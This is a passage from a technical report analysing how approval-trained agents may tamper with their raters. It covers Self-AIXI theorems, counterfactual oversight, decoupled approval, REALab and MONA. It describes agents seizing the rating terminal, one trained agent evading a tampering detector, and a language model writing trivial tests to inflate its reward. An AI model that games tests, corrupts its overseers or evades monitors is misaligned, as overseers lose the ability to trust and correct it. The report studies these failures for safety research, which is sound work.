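For example, if approval is 0.9 now and 0.8 next, and γ = 0.9, the reward is 0.18. (This γ is unrelated to the curvature in the retraining condition.) The critic concluded that optimal behaviour under either kind of training could involve the same long-term plans.

The critic also argues that the predictions an overseer needs to rate actions can sway the overseer. To train an agent that is good at difficult tasks, an overseer must approve of actions that lead to good outcomes later, and gaining power often leads to them. The critic imagines an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to slip in pro-AI propaganda. To rate the opening paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, reads the propaganda in the prediction, is swayed by it, and gives the opening a higher rating. An overseer who couldn't predict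 the book in that much detail also couldn't rate plans that depend on such detail, like the choice of bolts for a rocket.

The defenders replied that people make less dangerous mistakes when they rate actions than when they write reward functions. In one boat-racing game, an agent circled repeatedly to collect points. A person rating each move would not have approved of the circling. Similarly, an overseer who wants berries would disapprove on seeing the agent begin to take over the world to collect more of them. One defender added that many separately predicted approvals would have to fit together to form a dangerous policy. The critic answered that the approvals are not separate, because the overseer judges every action by the same expected result.

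There was also an objection to the equivalence argument. Suppose an agent gives every action a random score and takes the highest-scoring one. Some reward function makes that behaviour optimal too, but nobody would expect the agent to seek power. We therefore learn little from the formula until we know how the overseer arrives at the ratings. This objection seems right, and the critic's case depends on the argument about what the overseer has to know.

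Both sides agreed that training an agent on immediate ratings need not produce an agent that thinks only about the immediate future. They also agreed that an overseer who waits to see the consequences before rating gives the agent more opportunity to manipulate him. Arthur is in this situation when ratings come late. They disagreed mainly about whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences. Both were considering an overseer more capable than the agent, and one defender accepted that a less capable overseer would probably have to focus on consequences.

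Much of this dispute concerns Hugh's own ratings. If Hugh approves of gaining power because it looks useful, that is a serious failure, but Arthur's belief about himself does not contribute to it.

The critic also doubted that agents would learn to tamper by accident. Even basic precautions make it hard to find and change the code that computes a reward, so an agent that did so during training probably already wanted to. By the time it understood its training well enough to tamper, its goals would be largely set. In a separate discussion of an agent with a distant reward button, one participant expected the agent not to care about the button if it never pressed it early in training. Another replied that agents built to explore widely, such as those that beat the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, would press it as soon as they worked out how. If accidental tampering is rare, training is less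 likely to produce a drive to take control, and past tampering is less likely to explain Arthur's starting belief.

### How a drive and a belief combine

A drive and a belief can also work together. Suppose training gives Arthur a small taste for control, so that he adds a bonus d to the expected rating of HACK. The threshold becomes

(A − d) / (A + B).

With no bonus, Arthur hacks if he puts the probability p that he will hack above 0.4, as before. A bonus of d = 0.3 lowers this threshold to 0.2. If he then puts p at 0.25, he scores HACK at 0.70 and NULL at about 0.63, so he hacks. Without the bonus, the same belief would have left him at the safe fixed point. With the bonus but p = 0, he would have scored HACK at only 0.5 and NULL at 0.8. If d is above 0.6, he hacks even if he is certain beforehand that he won't.

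Christiano's claim holds in this limited form. Arthur can still seize the terminal when d is 0, but only if his prior, his training data, his record or an outsider has first raised his probability of a new rater above 0.4. His rule doesn't produce that belief on its own, and if he begins with neither the belief nor the drive, he has no reason to seize the terminal.

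## What has been proved about agents that predict their own actions?

Christiano described Arthur without proving how he would behave. Researchers have since proved theorems about other idealised agents that use a self-model, mostly to find out whether an agent can learn to act well by predicting itself instead of planning ahead. These agents maximise reward instead of following Arthur's rule, but like him they depend on beliefs about their own behaviour. The proofs help show when experience corrects a false one.

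### How Self-AIXI chooses

AIXI finds its next action by searching through everything it might do later, and it repeats the search after each observation. Some practical systems, such as the game-playing program MuZero, reduce computation by training a model to predict the moves their own search would pick. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea with Self-AIXI, an agent that searches only over its next action and predicts its later behaviour instead of searching over it.

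Self-AIXI has one set of beliefs about its environment and another about its own policy, meaning the rule that determines its action after any history. It values an action as follows:

Q(h, a) = the sum, over policies π and environments ν, of ω(π | h) × w(ν | h) × Q(π, ν, h, a)

Here h is the history so far and a is the action under consideration. The weight w(ν | h) is the probability that the agent is in environment ν, and ω(π | h) is the probability that it is following policy π, given what it has done. The last term is the discounted reward it would expect in ν if it took action a now and followed π from then on. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest total.

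At this point, Self-AIXI assumes it will take the later actions it predicts, whereas AIXI would assume the best possible ones. Self-AIXI then updates its self-model on the action it has just chosen. By the agent's own estimate, that action is at least as good as what the self-model would have done on average. The self-model therefore learns a slightly better policy, and the next choice improves on that policy. Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected gap between Self-AIXI's performance and AIXI's shrinks to zero. They also tested simplified versions of both agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in the other two.

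Self-AIXI uses its self-model only to predict its later actions, so its beliefs about itself can change its choice only if it has another action to come. In Arthur's toy case, a single action leads directly to a rating. Self-AIXI would treat the rating as its reward and use its environment model to predict who enters it. If the environment model were accurate, Self-AIXI would hack, as one-step AIXI does, whatever it believed about itself.

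### A false self-belief that lasts

The following example is original to this report. An agent plays the same game round after round and knows the payoffs. SAFE pays 0.5. ENTER leads to a second choice between GOOD, which pays 1, and BAD, which pays 0. Let q be the agent's probability that it will choose GOOD if it enters. It expects later rounds to go almost the same either way, so it compares SAFE's payoff of 0.5 with ENTER's expected payoff of q, and takes SAFE if q is below 0.5.

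If the agent entered, it would compare 1 with 0 and choose GOOD. The correct value of q is therefore 1, but the agent may never learn this. Suppose it gives some weight to two policies that each take ENTER one time in a hundred. After entering, one chooses GOOD and the other BAD, and the agent considers the BAD one more likely by 7 to 3, so q is 0.3. Both policies take SAFE 99 per cent of the time, so each round of SAFE reduces their weights by the same factor and leaves the ratio at 7 to 3. The agent could play a million rounds for 0.5 each without learning that it would have earned 1 by entering, whereas AIXI would take ENTER in the first round.

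It doesn't help if the agent also considers its true policy, which always takes SAFE but would choose GOOD if it were ever inside. Although the agent may become almost certain that this is its policy, it has to suppose that it has entered in order to calculate the value of ENTER. The true policy never enters, so the other two policies again determine q.

Arthur's belief that he will hack comes true when he acts on it. This agent, by contrast, has a false belief about the second choice and keeps that belief because the choice never arises, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

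### The condition that rules the example out

The proof for Self-AIXI relies on its self-model becoming accurate about the situations it reaches. To draw a conclusion about the best policy overall, Catt and colleagues must also account for situations it doesn't reach, so they assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy".

The proof applies the condition to the shortfall, which is the best achievable future value minus the value of following the self-model. The expected shortfall after the worst available action must be at most 1 + α times the expected shortfall after the action the agent takes, where 1 + α < 1/γ and γ is the discount factor.

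The SAFE and ENTER example breaks this condition. Suppose each round takes two steps, with the payoff on the second, and γ is 0.9. After SAFE, the shortfall is about 2.13, because the self-model leads to a payoff of 0.5 instead of 1 in nearly every later round. After ENTER, it is about 2.83, because the self-model also leads to 0.3 instead of 1 in the current round. The ratio of the second shortfall to the first is about 1.33, but the condition requires a ratio below 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

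Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic classes of environment. SAFE and ENTER is an ordinary environment, though the failure also requires an unlucky prior over policies. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues call the condition slightly unnatural and note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

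### A slip that resembles Arthur's rule

Wyeth and colleagues also found a mistake in the value formula. The formula weights policies by ω(π | h), the agent's beliefs before it acts, so the weights are the same for every action. But the action a is evidence about which policy the agent is following. The correct weight is ω(π | h, a), which the agent gets by updating as if it had taken a.

This difference can change which action the agent chooses. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.2 to a policy that always enters and then chooses GOOD, and 0.8 to one that enters one time in a hundred and then chooses BAD. Under the printed formula, ENTER is worth 0.2, so the agent takes SAFE. With the update, the probability of the first policy after ENTER rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or about 0.96, so the agent enters.

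Arthur's rule has the same form as the uncorrected Self-AIXI formula. He uses P(r), his overall probability for each rater, where a reward maximiser would use P(r | a). Both agents judge an action using beliefs they would have to give up if they took it. Arthur is designed to do this, but in Self-AIXI it is probably an accident, since Wyeth and colleagues find the formula inconsistent with the rest of the 2023 paper.

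Wyeth and colleagues say that the printed formula would make Self-AIXI a kind of one-step causal decision theorist, while the corrected formula would make it an evidential decision theorist. The first label doesn't apply to Arthur, whose rule fits neither theory.

### Can an agent's beliefs include the agent itself?

The proof also assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, which Catt and colleagues list as a limitation. In game theory, a learner has a "grain of truth" if its prior gives some probability to the truth. This is hard to arrange when the truth is the learner's own behaviour. If a programmer adds the agent's policy to the ones it considers, the self-model changes, so the agent may choose differently, and its new policy may not be among them.

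Allowing every computable policy doesn't solve the problem, because a program can make predictions of its own output false. For example, a program could receive a yes-or-no prediction of whether it is more than 50 per cent likely to output 1. If it outputs 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no", both predictions are wrong.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above a given cut-off, even if the program itself consults the oracle. If the probability is exactly at the cut-off, the oracle may answer at random. This lets it handle a program that consults the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite. The oracle can say "yes" half the time, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. That probability is at the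 cut-off, so either answer is allowed.

Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a class of policies that includes a version of Self-AIXI defined over that same class. In one of their theorems, the policies and the environments share the oracle. This fills the gap about the agent's own policy but leaves the off-policy condition unproved. No ordinary program can compute such an oracle exactly. For some reflective oracles, a program can produce estimates that approach the right answers, but it cannot determine how close they are.

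A reflective oracle makes an agent's self-predictions consistent but not necessarily safe. Suppose Arthur asks the oracle whether he is more than 40 per cent likely to hack, and hacks if it answers "yes". The oracle is consistent if it always answers "yes", always answers "no", or answers "yes" 40 per cent of the time. The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which of these three fixed points occurs.

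### Repairing the proof with random exploration

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the off-policy condition by making the agent explore. Its version of Self-AIXI takes its best action with probability 1 − τ and a uniformly random action with probability τ. The main theorem is about a different agent, AIQI, which predicts its own future rewards directly and has no model of the environment. Kim and Lee then prove the lemmas needed for Self-AIXI and report that the remaining steps carry over almost word for word.

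In every environment in its class, Self-AIXI's value eventually stays within ε of the best achievable value, with probability 1. The proof's main assumption is a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's beliefs include both its own exploring policy and the true environment. The basic setting also has finitely many actions and a fixed discount factor.

The proof first shows that the agent's predictions become accurate along the path it follows. Exploration then extends this to other paths, because it gives each of the |A| actions a probability of at least τ/|A| at every step, and so any particular sequence of k actions a probability of at least (τ/|A|)^k. A large error about such a sequence would therefore add to the error in the agent's overall predictions, which is shrinking. So the agent eventually makes nearly the best single choice, given how it will act later, even in situations a few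 steps off its usual path.

Kim and Lee then bound the total loss by the loss from one choice plus γ times the loss that remains afterwards. Repeating this step L times leaves a remainder of at most γ^L, which becomes negligible as L grows.

Exploration itself still reduces performance. Working through the proof with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1 gives a long-run gap of at most 2τ/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, this bound is 0.02 when τ is 0.001, but it rises to 0.2 when τ is 0.01, which is a weak guarantee.

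In the SAFE and ENTER game, suppose τ is 0.1. The agent now enters by accident in at least 5 per cent of rounds, and once inside it chooses GOOD 95 per cent of the time. As its self-model learns this, q rises towards 0.95 and the agent begins to prefer ENTER. It eventually averages about 0.93 per round, less than 1 because it still makes random moves.

This works only if the agent learns from its own behaviour. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can go wrong when it learns from another player's record, using an example close to SAFE and ENTER. An episode gives a reward of 1 if the player makes the right move at every step, and nothing if the player starts correctly but later makes a wrong move. Any other opening move gives a small reward δ. The player who produced the record chose each opening move at random and, after a right opening, finished correctly only a fraction δ/2 of the time. With δ at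 0.3, the right opening looks worth 0.15 and any other looks worth 0.3. AIQI therefore avoids the right opening except when it explores, although it could get a reward of 1 by starting there and continuing correctly.

### Agents whose beliefs about themselves and the world are linked

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two sets of beliefs. Its embedded Bayesian agents consider whole "universes", each of which describes the agent and its surroundings together. Such an agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, and its actions can be evidence about the rest of the world.

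The difference shows when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. For example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that gives its copy a 50 per cent chance of cooperating, whatever it does itself, expects 1.5 from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting, so it defects. An embedded agent that is certain its copy will act as it does compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

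Meulemans and colleagues argue that such links follow naturally from preferring simple explanations, because a universe containing similar agents has a shorter description than one containing unrelated agents. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each agent responds as well as possible to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. The proof needs further conditions to ensure that the agents approach an equilibrium based on the true similarities. They also construct the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. It provides a grain of truth without a reflective oracle.

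With linked beliefs, Arthur would no longer use the same forecast of the rater for both actions. This would remove the loop, but in the toy case he would hack regardless of p, as one-step AIXI does.

Linked beliefs also don't settle the endless chain in which each of Arthur's later selves rates the one before. Suppose Tuesday's Arthur is sure that Wednesday's Arthur will choose as he does. If he praises, he expects a later self who rewards praise, and if he blames, he expects one who rewards blame, so either choice earns him a reward of 1.

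### Hibbard's attempt to prevent corruption

Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, designed a self-predicting agent with reward tampering in mind. A real agent can't simulate what it would work out if it had a faster computer, but it can learn from experience that more computing power tends to bring better results. For example, a chess program could learn how its playing strength depends on its search depth.

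At each step, the agent calculates how much discounted value followed each of its past actions and adds these values to its history as if they were observations. It then looks for the program that best explains the expanded history, preferring short programs. That program includes a model of how the agent's own values arise. The agent uses the program to predict the value of each possible next action and takes the action with the highest predicted value, without planning further ahead.

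Hibbard wanted the values to come from people, as simulated by the agent's model of the world. But an action may change the people who judge it, so the design must specify when their values are taken. If the agent keeps consulting people as they are at the time, it follows their values as they develop, but it can gain by making people easier to please. If it judges every action by the values people hold at one common date, and moves that date forward from time to time, it has no such incentive. But it might then prefer to remove the part of its own design that moves the date.

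His answer was to judge each action by the ratings of people as they were just before it, and to score the action 0 if it later makes people rate the same events more highly. In the toy case, Hugh rates HACK 0.2 beforehand and hacked Hugh rates it 1.0 afterwards, so HACK scores 0.

Hibbard offered three versions of the test. The strictest forbids a rise in people's ratings at any later time, the second forbids a rise on average, and the third forbids a rise in a sum that gives more weight to later changes. Suppose an action changes the ratings by −0.3, 0 and +0.2 at three successive times. It fails the strictest test because of the final rise, but passes the second because the average change is negative. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, it fails the third because the weighted sum is positive: 1 × (−0.3) + 2 × 0 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.3. All three versions could penalise harmless actions, such as teaching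 people to appreciate good work they had undervalued.

The agent gives these zeros to actions it has already taken. Whether it avoids corrupting people in future depends on how well its model generalises from past cases, and it may have no past case that resembles a takeover. Hibbard acknowledged it was hard to imagine a proof that the model would prevent such actions, but thought it might be possible to estimate the probability instead.

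### Rewriting rewards during exploration

The theorems about Self-AIXI concern an agent that receives a reward from its environment at each step and keeps an unaltered record of it. All reward counts towards the agent's performance, including reward it gets by tampering. Suppose ENTER means seizing the terminal, and GOOD means typing in a reward of 1. An agent with q at 0.3 leaves the terminal alone because it has a false belief about what it would do there. Random exploration corrects the belief, and the agent ends up seizing the terminal in 95 per cent of rounds, which is an improvement in performance by the theorem's standard.

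The theorems don't apply if an exploratory action lets the agent rewrite rewards it has already received. The proofs assume that evidence accumulates, so that false hypotheses lose weight and don't regain it, but an agent that edits its record can restore them. AIQI can handle delayed information because it waits a fixed number of steps before calculating an action's return, but Arthur's ratings may arrive at any time, from whoever controls the terminal then.

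Exploration can also do permanent damage. With τ at 0.01 and two actions, the agent has at least a 0.5 per cent chance of taking each action at every step. If one of them irreversibly seizes the rating process, the chance that the agent avoids it for a thousand steps is at most 0.995^1000, or about 0.7 per cent. Catt and colleagues mention a related result that agents meeting certain stronger standards of optimality are certain to die. Kim and Lee's guarantee doesn't prevent irreversible mistakes either, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current position. If a takeover fixes every later reward at the same value, all policies are equally good from then on, so the gap between the agent and the best policy is zero.

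## Which designs prevent the loop?

Arthur's loop needs several conditions at once, so a designer can prevent it by removing one of them. Most proposals either stop an action from affecting its own rating or make it impossible to seize the terminal with a single action.

### Small actions

Christiano suggests keeping actions small to remove the condition that one action is enough for a takeover. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends, for a training method described below, steps safely smaller than the smallest one in which the agent could have an unacceptably dangerous effect. A step might be one turn of dialogue or one request to a website. It could be much longer for a weak agent, but nobody knows how short it would have to be for a strongly superhuman one.

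People can judge a high-level action, such as "fetch the parts from the storeroom", more easily than low-level ones, such as each command to a robot's motors. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, expect real systems trained on approval to choose among high-level actions. They warn that one such action can set off a long series of low-level ones, and that tampering could happen somewhere in the series.

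The size of the actions also matters less if the ratings come late, because Arthur will begin a ten-step takeover if he is certain of completing it. If Hugh instead rates each step before the next one starts, he is still at the terminal for the first nine, and Arthur expects a low rating for any step that Hugh recognises as part of a takeover. Only the tenth step can change who rates it. Arthur might still reach that point by accident, or because the first nine steps looked useful for another reason, and he would then face the original toy case.

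### Rating an action before it happens

Hugh could also enter his rating before Arthur acts. Uesato and colleagues describe a version in which the agent sends a person a written description of a proposed action, the person rates the action, and the agent then carries it out. The agent could also skip any action rated too low.

If the current overseer enters the ratings while still in charge, a later rater no longer determines the rating of today's action. In the toy case, Hugh enters 0.8 for NULL and 0.2 for HACK while he is in charge, so Arthur chooses NULL whatever he believes about himself.

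Uesato and colleagues call this scheme impractical because the agent must wait for a person at every step. If Hugh needs a minute for each rating, he can give 480 in an eight-hour day, but a program might make that many decisions in a few seconds. Hugh also can no longer lower a rating if he learns a week later that an action did harm. Allowing such corrections was the usual reason for accepting late ratings.

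Even then, Hugh reads Arthur's written proposal before he rates it, so the proposal itself could contain the argument that unhinges him. The protection also covers only the action that Hugh is rating. If somebody has already taken over the terminal, that person will rate today's proposals, no matter how promptly the ratings are given.

### Rating an action as if it had not happened

Christiano preferred to ask how Hugh would rate an action if Arthur didn't take it. Hugh could then rate it at any time, because in that scenario the action never affected him. This too is meant to stop an action from influencing its own rating.

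The wording needs care, as the toy case shows. (This calculation is not Christiano's.) If Arthur doesn't take HACK, Hugh keeps the terminal and gives HACK 0.2. But with only two actions, not taking NULL means taking HACK, so a hacked Hugh would rate NULL, and he would give it 0.1. Arthur would compare 0.1 with 0.2 and hack. The designers should therefore have Hugh rate both actions under the same supposition, for example that Arthur leaves the terminal alone. Hugh then gives NULL 0.8 and HACK 0.2, and Arthur chooses NULL.

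The remaining difficulty is finding out what Hugh would have said. If Arthur learns from examples and acts on every decision, he only sees ratings from worlds where his actions took effect. He could extrapolate from these to a world where he hadn't acted, but no rating would show that he had extrapolated wrongly.

### Counterfactual oversight

Designers can create the missing examples by asking Hugh for ratings on randomly chosen occasions. In Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, people label a random subset of the cases a system handles and use them to continue training it. They decide whether to label a case only after the system has responded to it. If the system can't predict which cases they will choose, the cases it trains on can't differ noticeably from the rest, so good behaviour on the labelled cases must carry over to the unlabelled ones.

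In this arrangement, a person can oversee many decisions with little effort. The system predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction, and the person actually rates perhaps one decision in a thousand, or far fewer. The person can rate those slowly and thoroughly because the system doesn't have to wait for the ratings before making its other decisions.

Random selection alone doesn't break the loop. If Arthur carries out every decision, including those that Hugh will rate, a hack still changes the rater in the selected cases. The chance that Hugh is hacked is p whether or not the coin picks a decision, and the threshold stays at 0.4.

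The essay *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* adds the necessary precaution for oracles, which are systems that only answer questions. When a question is randomly selected for training, the oracle's answer stays hidden until somebody has independently recorded the correct answer, so the oracle can't influence the label. For Arthur, this would mean withholding his chosen action in the selected cases while Hugh rates both options. Arthur must then predict what Hugh will enter if this decision is selected. HACK would have had no effect in that case, so Arthur expects 0.8 for NULL and 0.2 for HACK for any value of p. He uses the same prediction for the decisions that go ahead.

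This also requires Hugh to rate decisions quickly. If he takes a week to rate a selected decision, Arthur will have carried out many others in the meantime, and one of them might have been a hack. Arthur's expectations about himself would then affect the forecast again.

One of the further problems the essay lists is that a hostile agent might take over the training signal. Locking up Arthur's action prevents him from helping an outsider in the selected cases, but the outsider might take the terminal alone before the rating arrives. If e is the probability of that, the lock reduces the weight on hacked Hugh's ratings from e + (1 − e)h to e. Arthur now refuses to help if he thinks e is 0.2, however sure he was that he would help, but he still helps if he thinks e is 0.5.

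A commenter on the essay pointed out that several groups might build such oracles separately. While one group's answer is locked away, everyone can still read the other groups' answers and act on them. The oracles could then learn from each other's influence to make manipulative predictions, unless the groups agreed to lock all their answers away at the same times. Several copies of Arthur with separate coins would have the same problem.

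Another exchange was about what training produces. One system might try to match the independent label, while another might try to get a good score from the grading machinery by any means. The two behave identically in training as long as neither can interfere with the grading, so the designers can't tell from the scores which one they have. The essay's author first claimed that supervised training would rule out reward hacking and self-confirming predictions, but later changed their mind.

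Rare failures are also a practical limit. If chance selects one decision in a thousand, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the designers let Arthur's first attempted hack through. Christiano's guarantee covers typical behaviour across many cases, so it helps little when a single action can be irreversible.

### How decoupled approval works

Decoupled approval also separates the action Hugh rates from the action the agent takes, but it lets every action go ahead. Uesato and colleagues study myopic agents whose policy gives a probability to each available action. In the policy-gradient version, which trains the agent by adjusting these probabilities directly, each step goes as follows.

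1. The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently draws a second action from the same policy, the query.
3. It receives a rating of the query. If the action it took tampered with the rating process, this rating may be corrupted.
4. It adjusts its policy in proportion to the rating, so that a high rating makes the query more likely in future.

Ordinary training on approval is the same except that the agent always asks about the action it has just taken. If that action inflates the rating, the agent learns to repeat it.

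In symbols, the agent changes its policy's parameters by α × d × ∇log π(k), where k is the query, d is the rating received and α sets the size of the step. The last factor is the direction that makes k more likely. Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering adds the same amount c to the rating of every query. The average update then splits into two parts:

average of [Hugh's rating × ∇log π(k)] + average of c × average of ∇log π(k)

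The second part splits into a product because the query is independent of the action, and so of c. The average of ∇log π(k) is always zero because probabilities must add up to 1, so the second part is zero. Only the first part remains, which is the update the agent would have received without tampering.

For example, suppose HACK adds 1 to every rating, and Hugh's own ratings are still 0.8 for NULL and 0.2 for HACK. An agent that asks about its own action sees 0.8 after NULL and 1.2 after HACK, so it learns to hack. An agent that hacks half the time but asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes sees an average of 1.3 for NULL and 0.7 for HACK. NULL leads by 0.6, as it does in Hugh's own ratings, and this gap is the same at any rate of hacking.

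Another version uses Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action and usually takes the best. Independence at each step isn't enough here, because while the agent favours the tampering action, it both takes that action and asks about it more often. Inflated ratings therefore tend to coincide with questions about tampering. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making larger updates for queries the agent was unlikely to choose.

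The test of the correction used a tiny environment where tampering added 10 points to the ratings and the honest action deserved a rating 1 point higher than the tampering action. The agent favoured the honest action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, in 15 runs without it, and in none with ordinary approval training.

### The REALab experiments

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) is a simulated 3D world for studying tampering. Most simulators send the reward to the agent through a channel it can't touch. In REALab, the distance between two blocks determines the feedback, and the blocks are in the same rooms as the agent, so it can change its own feedback by pushing or throwing one. Moving one of the blocks corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading.

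In the main task, the agent could collect small apples worth 1 each and a large one worth 10, which was behind a locked door. Standing on a sensor opened the door, and taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to gather the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

A neural network that had learned the task from true rewards served as the rater in place of a human. It was not designed to penalise tampering, because in practice an overseer may not recognise tampering.

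| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Plain approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Plain approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained on true rewards had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent presumably came from bumping into them. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that figure. The largest drop in tampering was between standard training and plain approval. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to myopia, since an agent that optimises only the next rating has no reason to look for the blocks. The plain-approval agent tampered only when it came across a block while collecting apples.

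Another design used a trained detector to penalise tampering. The detector worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

In a second task, the rater did penalise tampering, and decoupling made no clear difference. Plain approval led to tampering in 1 per cent of episodes with either method, and decoupled approval led to it in 1 or 3 per cent, depending on the method. Each result in these experiments averages only two training runs, although the runs mostly agreed closely.

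Uesato and colleagues believed theirs was the first experimental study of tampering incentives in agents controlled by neural networks. These agents only steered an avatar around a few rooms, so as evidence about capable systems the study is now mainly of historical interest. It also didn't test Arthur's problem, because moving a block typically adds a constant to later readings and so doesn't create a hacked Hugh who prefers HACK to NULL.

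### Decoupled approval has the same threshold

If we assume that tampering shifts all ratings equally, hacked Hugh still prefers NULL, so the loop cannot arise. To test whether decoupled approval prevents the loop, we therefore have to drop this assumption and use hacked Hugh's actual ratings. The derivation below is original to this report.

Let p be the probability that the policy chooses HACK, and let one parameter z set it by p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose Hugh gets the terminal back after every step. When the query is HACK, ∇log π(k) is 1 − p, and when it is NULL, it is −p. The agent asks about HACK with probability p and about NULL with probability 1 − p, so the average update to z is proportional to

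p(1 − p) × (average rating of HACK − average rating of NULL).

Because the action is independent of the query, both averages give hacked Hugh a weight of p and Hugh a weight of 1 − p. Their difference is pB − (1 − p)A, just as in Arthur's own comparison. The average update is therefore proportional to

p(1 − p)[pB − (1 − p)A].

The average update is positive when p is above A/(A + B) and negative when p is below it, so training has the same threshold as Arthur. In the toy case, A is 0.6 and B is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.4. If the policy starts at p = 0.5, the average update is proportional to 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.04, and training moves the policy towards HACK. If A were 0.9 and B were 0.6, the threshold would be 0.6. From the same start, the average update would be proportional to about −0.04, and training would move the policy towards NULL.

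The agent doesn't need a self-model for this to happen. In Arthur's case p was a belief about what he would do, whereas here it is how often the policy actually hacks. A policy that hacks often gets many of its ratings from hacked Hugh, and those ratings train it to hack more.

Plain approval training does worse in the toy case. Like one-step AIXI, it favours HACK from any starting point, whereas a policy trained with decoupled approval learns to stop hacking if it starts at p = 0.1. But if hacked Hugh gives HACK an approval of only 0.7, plain approval learns NULL, while decoupled approval still learns HACK when the policy starts above p = 0.5. Decoupling therefore removes the ordinary incentive to tamper but can introduce a self-confirming loop.

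Uesato and colleagues recognised that their assumption was too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the ratings of questions about those same actions. They suggested that the method might still work if the agent is sufficiently unlikely to choose such an action at each step. The derivation supports this and gives a threshold of A/(A + B) for that probability in the two-action case.

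The threshold describes only the average update. Individual updates are random, so a few chance hacks could decide the result near the threshold. A permanent takeover is more serious because hacked Hugh would then enter every later rating, and the average update would become p(1 − p)B, which is positive for any p strictly between 0 and 1. If p stayed near 0.05, the chance of at least one hack within twenty steps would be about 64 per cent. A small starting probability therefore helps only if training reduces it quickly or Hugh can recover the terminal.

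Decoupled approval is also harder for the overseer, Hugh, who has to rate actions without ever seeing their results. The proof assumes that he rates them accurately. Most of the agents in the experiments trained for about 100 million steps, which would be far too many for a human to rate.

### Judging plans by the current overseer

Arthur could avoid the problem by asking what Hugh thinks of a plan now, instead of predicting what rating somebody will enter later. Agents that judge plans by their current reward function use the same idea, with a formula in place of Hugh. A plan to brainwash Hugh might lead to excellent ratings afterwards, but Hugh would reject it if asked beforehand. In the toy case, only Hugh's ratings of 0.8 and 0.2 count, so Arthur doesn't forecast the rater and p isn't used.

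With this design, the agent doesn't depend on later ratings, and Hugh doesn't have to veto each action in person. Hugh can also approve of being consulted again tomorrow, or of changes to the agent's design. An agent with a fixed reward function might instead protect that function from correction.

The first difficulty is that no person could inspect all the plans. Even a human considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, and an AI's plans might be in a form that nobody can read. The agent would therefore need a learned model of Hugh to judge its plans, and the designers would have to ensure that the model stayed accurate on unfamiliar ones. If the model misjudged a takeover, the agent would receive no later rating to correct the error.

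The second difficulty is that Hugh, or a model of him, may not be competent to judge an idea in advance. He may have no opinion about a line of research he has never heard of, which limits the agent to ideas he can follow. When he rates results instead, he can see that a new material is strong without understanding how the agent made it.

A 2026 proposal compares this design to human pride. Suppose a woman is proud of her honesty, partly because a man she admires values honesty. She would love his praise, but she wouldn't trick him into thinking her honest, even though the trick might work, because she can imagine his disgust at the plan while she is still considering it. The example suggests that a capable mind can judge its plans this way, but it doesn't show how to build one, and the researcher who made the proposal doesn't know whether it leads to a safe design. A reader objected that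 if the imagined approval drifts away from what is good, no feedback will correct it.

### MONA

MONA adds an overseer's approval to the reward for each step. Farquhar and colleagues require the overseer to judge the action for themselves, without observing what it leads to. If MONA were used on Arthur, later events would no longer determine today's rating, and Arthur would have no reason to spend several steps preparing a takeover.

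The MONA paper proves that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval but not later ones, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control them all. Three experiments compared the two kinds of training, using the same rewards for both and changing only how far into the future the agent was trained to maximize reward.

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved each programming problem by writing ten tests and then a program. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much they covered. The reward for the program depended on how many of those tests it passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then a poor program that passed them. The model scored well in training but badly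 on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but wrote better programs, and this held across ten runs of each method.

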